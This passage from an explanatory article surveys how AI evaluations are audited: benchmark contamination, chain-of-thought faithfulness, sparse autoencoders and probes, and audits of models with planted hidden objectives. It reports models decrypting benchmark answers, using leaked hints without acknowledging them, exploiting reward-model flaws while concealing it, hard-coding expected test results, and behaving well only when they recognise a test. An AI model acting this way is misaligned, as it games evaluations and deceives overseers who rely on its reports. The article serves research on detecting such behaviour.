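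OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, mostly because of faulty tests or instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision that repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The revision also prevents agents from looking up solutions during the test, but it can't undo memorisation during training.

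Blocking access during the test matters because an agent with a web browser can find leaked answers that were never in its training data. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers.

### How much a leaked test raises the score

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of contamination by causing it. He created 2,048 coding tasks, each with four possible values to insert into a program. Nothing in the task showed which value was correct, so a model that had not seen the answers could only guess and would be right about 25% of the time. Singh trained two versions of each model. One saw the answers to half of the tasks, and the other saw the answers to the remaining half. The effect of exposure is

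$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^{\text{seen}} - Y_i^{\text{unseen}}\right)$$

where $Y_i^{\text{seen}}$ is the accuracy on task $i$ of the version that saw its answer, and $Y_i^{\text{unseen}}$ is the accuracy of the other version. Each task serves as its own comparison, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result.

Exposure to the answers in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two programming languages. This is strong evidence that contamination raises scores, but developers can't correct a real benchmark score by subtracting these figures, because the effect varied with the model and the type of task. It probably also depends on how often an answer appears in the training data.

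Xiao and Cheng estimated the effect in existing models by comparing accuracy on original and paraphrased questions. They subtracted the same difference for an uncontaminated model, because paraphrasing can make a question harder. On one benchmark, even uncontaminated models did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases. For models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, the corrected difference averaged 18.7 points.

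In 47 publicly released models, the typical difference was zero and 95% of the estimates were 3.5 points or less. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ranking the models by paraphrased questions instead of the originals gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. By contrast, one of the deliberately contaminated models fell 10 places on GSM8K. Contamination that affects all models about equally leaves their ranking intact, so it may have little effect on which model someone chooses, even when every score is too high.

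This method can miss contamination if memorised answers also help with paraphrased questions. In Singh's experiment, exposure helped almost as much after the tasks were reworded, although the reworded tasks kept the code names linked to the answers. Because their method also missed models trained on the paraphrases themselves, Xiao and Cheng repeated the ranking with newly written questions. The correlation was still 0.972. But the 47 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

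### Whether a model's reasoning reveals a leaked answer

Many recent models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. GPT-5.2's chain of thought happened to mention the leaked parameter, but a model can also use a leaked answer without mentioning it. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often this happens by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it:

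$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers the hint changed and the reasoning acknowledged it}}{\text{answers the hint changed}}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. For each of five kinds of hint, the table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint when it had changed the answer.

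| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen's team found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that his criterion for acknowledgement was broader. Judging the same answers differently raised the overall rate to 82.6%. These percentages depend heavily on the test, so none of them can be used as a general rate for how often models reveal what influenced them.

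Models acknowledged the hints that resemble leaked answers relatively often, but Young's hints were wrong, whereas a leaked test answer is usually correct. He cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, they will seldom mention in their reasoning the kind of leak that inflates a score.

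Even a low rate of acknowledgement can be useful to a developer who reads many chains of thought. Suppose the reasoning acknowledges a leak in 25% of the cases where the model uses it, independently each time. A developer who reads ten such cases has a 94% chance of seeing at least one acknowledgement. At a rate of 2%, the chance is 18%. A user who reads only one answer is less likely to see one, especially if the software hides the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers.

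*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports incomplete reasoning on ordinary questions too, without planted hints. For example, a model may answer yes to two contradictory questions and justify each answer with a different argument.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Developers can also examine the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to detect something specific, such as whether a user wants help with a crime. If $a$ is the list of internal numbers, the probe estimates the probability

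$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

and learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. Someone must therefore decide beforehand what to look for, as with TCAV on images.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of patterns $d_j$ and describes each list of internal numbers as a combination of a few of them:

$$a \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

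Training makes this approximation as close as possible while keeping most of the amounts $z_j$ at zero. People or other AI systems then name each pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strong. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei reports that the company found more than 30 million patterns in one of its models, including one for hedging or hesitating. An SAE might reveal a fault that nobody suspected, because nobody has to choose the patterns in advance.

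However, an SAE's patterns may not match the concepts a model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known patterns, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of the patterns.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a fault without knowing what it was. Like the researchers who planted watermarks in pictures, Marks's team created the fault themselves. Language models often learn from a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The team first trained a language model on documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal this. The model also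 began to exploit flaws that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams investigated the model. Three could examine its internal values and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only question the model and did not find the objective. Amodei writes that some teams made productive use of interpretability tools. But the successful teams also had the documents that described the flaws, so the exercise can't show whether they needed to look inside the model, or whether the fourth team failed because it lacked the internal values or because it lacked the training data.

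In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, which could repeat the same audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that contains the expected test results instead of solving the problem. They made four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to reveal it. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

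| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Results of an automated set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

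The three best tools only control what the model reads and writes, and each uses a second AI system to generate varied prompts. Without the second system, the three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation.

Tools that use internal values helped mainly with the easiest group of models, which learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training in concealment. They raised the average success rate for this group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four percentage points for models with the stronger training in concealment. SAEs helped little overall, but they did help the agent find one group's scepticism about AI regulation. It found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts without an SAE and in eight with an SAE. Two of the tools that only prompt the model succeeded in 15.

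Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right clue without helping the agent. When a model had learned to write expected test results into its code, the SAE pointed to patterns related to the input and output of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The data scientists had the same difficulty when they looked at a jump in income at age 38 and did not recognise the data as false.

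Sheshadri's team used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable agent might make better use of the tools. They also caution that a fault planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. *How to train your model organism* (October 2026) reported an audit of 163 models with planted medical biases. For gender biases, one internal tool gave less relevant information about models that had kept more of their original quality in conversation (correlation −0.40). This suggests that clumsy planting can make a tool look better than it is. For race biases, however, the same tool gave more information about models that were more accurate on the medical tasks (correlation 0.49), so the effect of planting is not simple.

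### The dispute over practical value

Amodei argued that research on models' internals is urgent, partly because testing has limits. A model that deceives people may behave well whenever it is tested, so good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe. He compared the problem to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He thought AI might match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027, perhaps before anyone could reliably check such systems from the inside. He urged companies to invest more in this research, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

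A month earlier, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published disappointing results from a practical test of SAEs: detecting harmful requests, including ones that used new tricks to get past a model's safeguards. They expected a classifier based on a few SAE patterns to handle new tricks better than a linear probe, because it would be less likely to learn spurious signals. But the linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new data. Classifiers based on a single SAE pattern did much worse, and those based on about 20 worked on familiar kinds of request but did distinctly worse on new ones. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

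The SAE did help them find a fault in their data. One of the patterns that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The researchers looked into this and found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They corrected this and other differences in format before the comparison, so the successful linear probe had benefited from the SAE. Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed the problem with probes alone. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could identify spurious signals about as well.

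In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers choose a concrete task on which they can measure success, such as finding a model's hidden goal, and try the simplest methods first. These include changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought and training a probe. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody expected. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead.

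One reader objected in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, citing Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small practical improvements. Under the proposal, researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they should limit open exploration to about two weeks and then test what they have learned on a task. The objection has some force as an argument about which research to fund, but it gives a developer who must check a model this month no reason to choose an SAE over a simpler tool that works better.

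Amodei's argument is also more about what developers need than what existing tools can do, and he acknowledges a gap between theory and practical value. AuditBench suggests the gap was still wide in early 2026, since its most successful tools did not examine the model's internal values.

### Checks before release

A check that Anthropic made before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 supports both sides of the dispute. As *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts, the model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. Researchers compared its internal values on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction $v$ associated with being tested. They then subtracted some of this direction while the model was running:

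$$a' = a - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With this adjustment, called steering, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Amodei was right that good behaviour in a test can be misleading, and the researchers learned this by working with internal values. But the simple direction worked at least as well as the SAEs they tried.

The 8% figure may differ from the rate at which the unaltered model would misbehave in use, because steering can have side effects. The DeepMind team describes ruling these out as a central difficulty. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, which gave the agent false leads.

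By 2026, checks at release also covered contamination. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a coding benchmark of the same name, describes how Anthropic screened three other coding benchmarks for its Claude Opus 4.7 model and left problems that showed signs of memorisation out of its headline scores. *SWE Atlas* also compares models' solutions with the original programmers' code and finds much less overlap than would be expected from copying, but notes that this does not rule out contamination. A model that remembered only a required name such as `edit_only` could write the rest of the solution itself and pass the same check.
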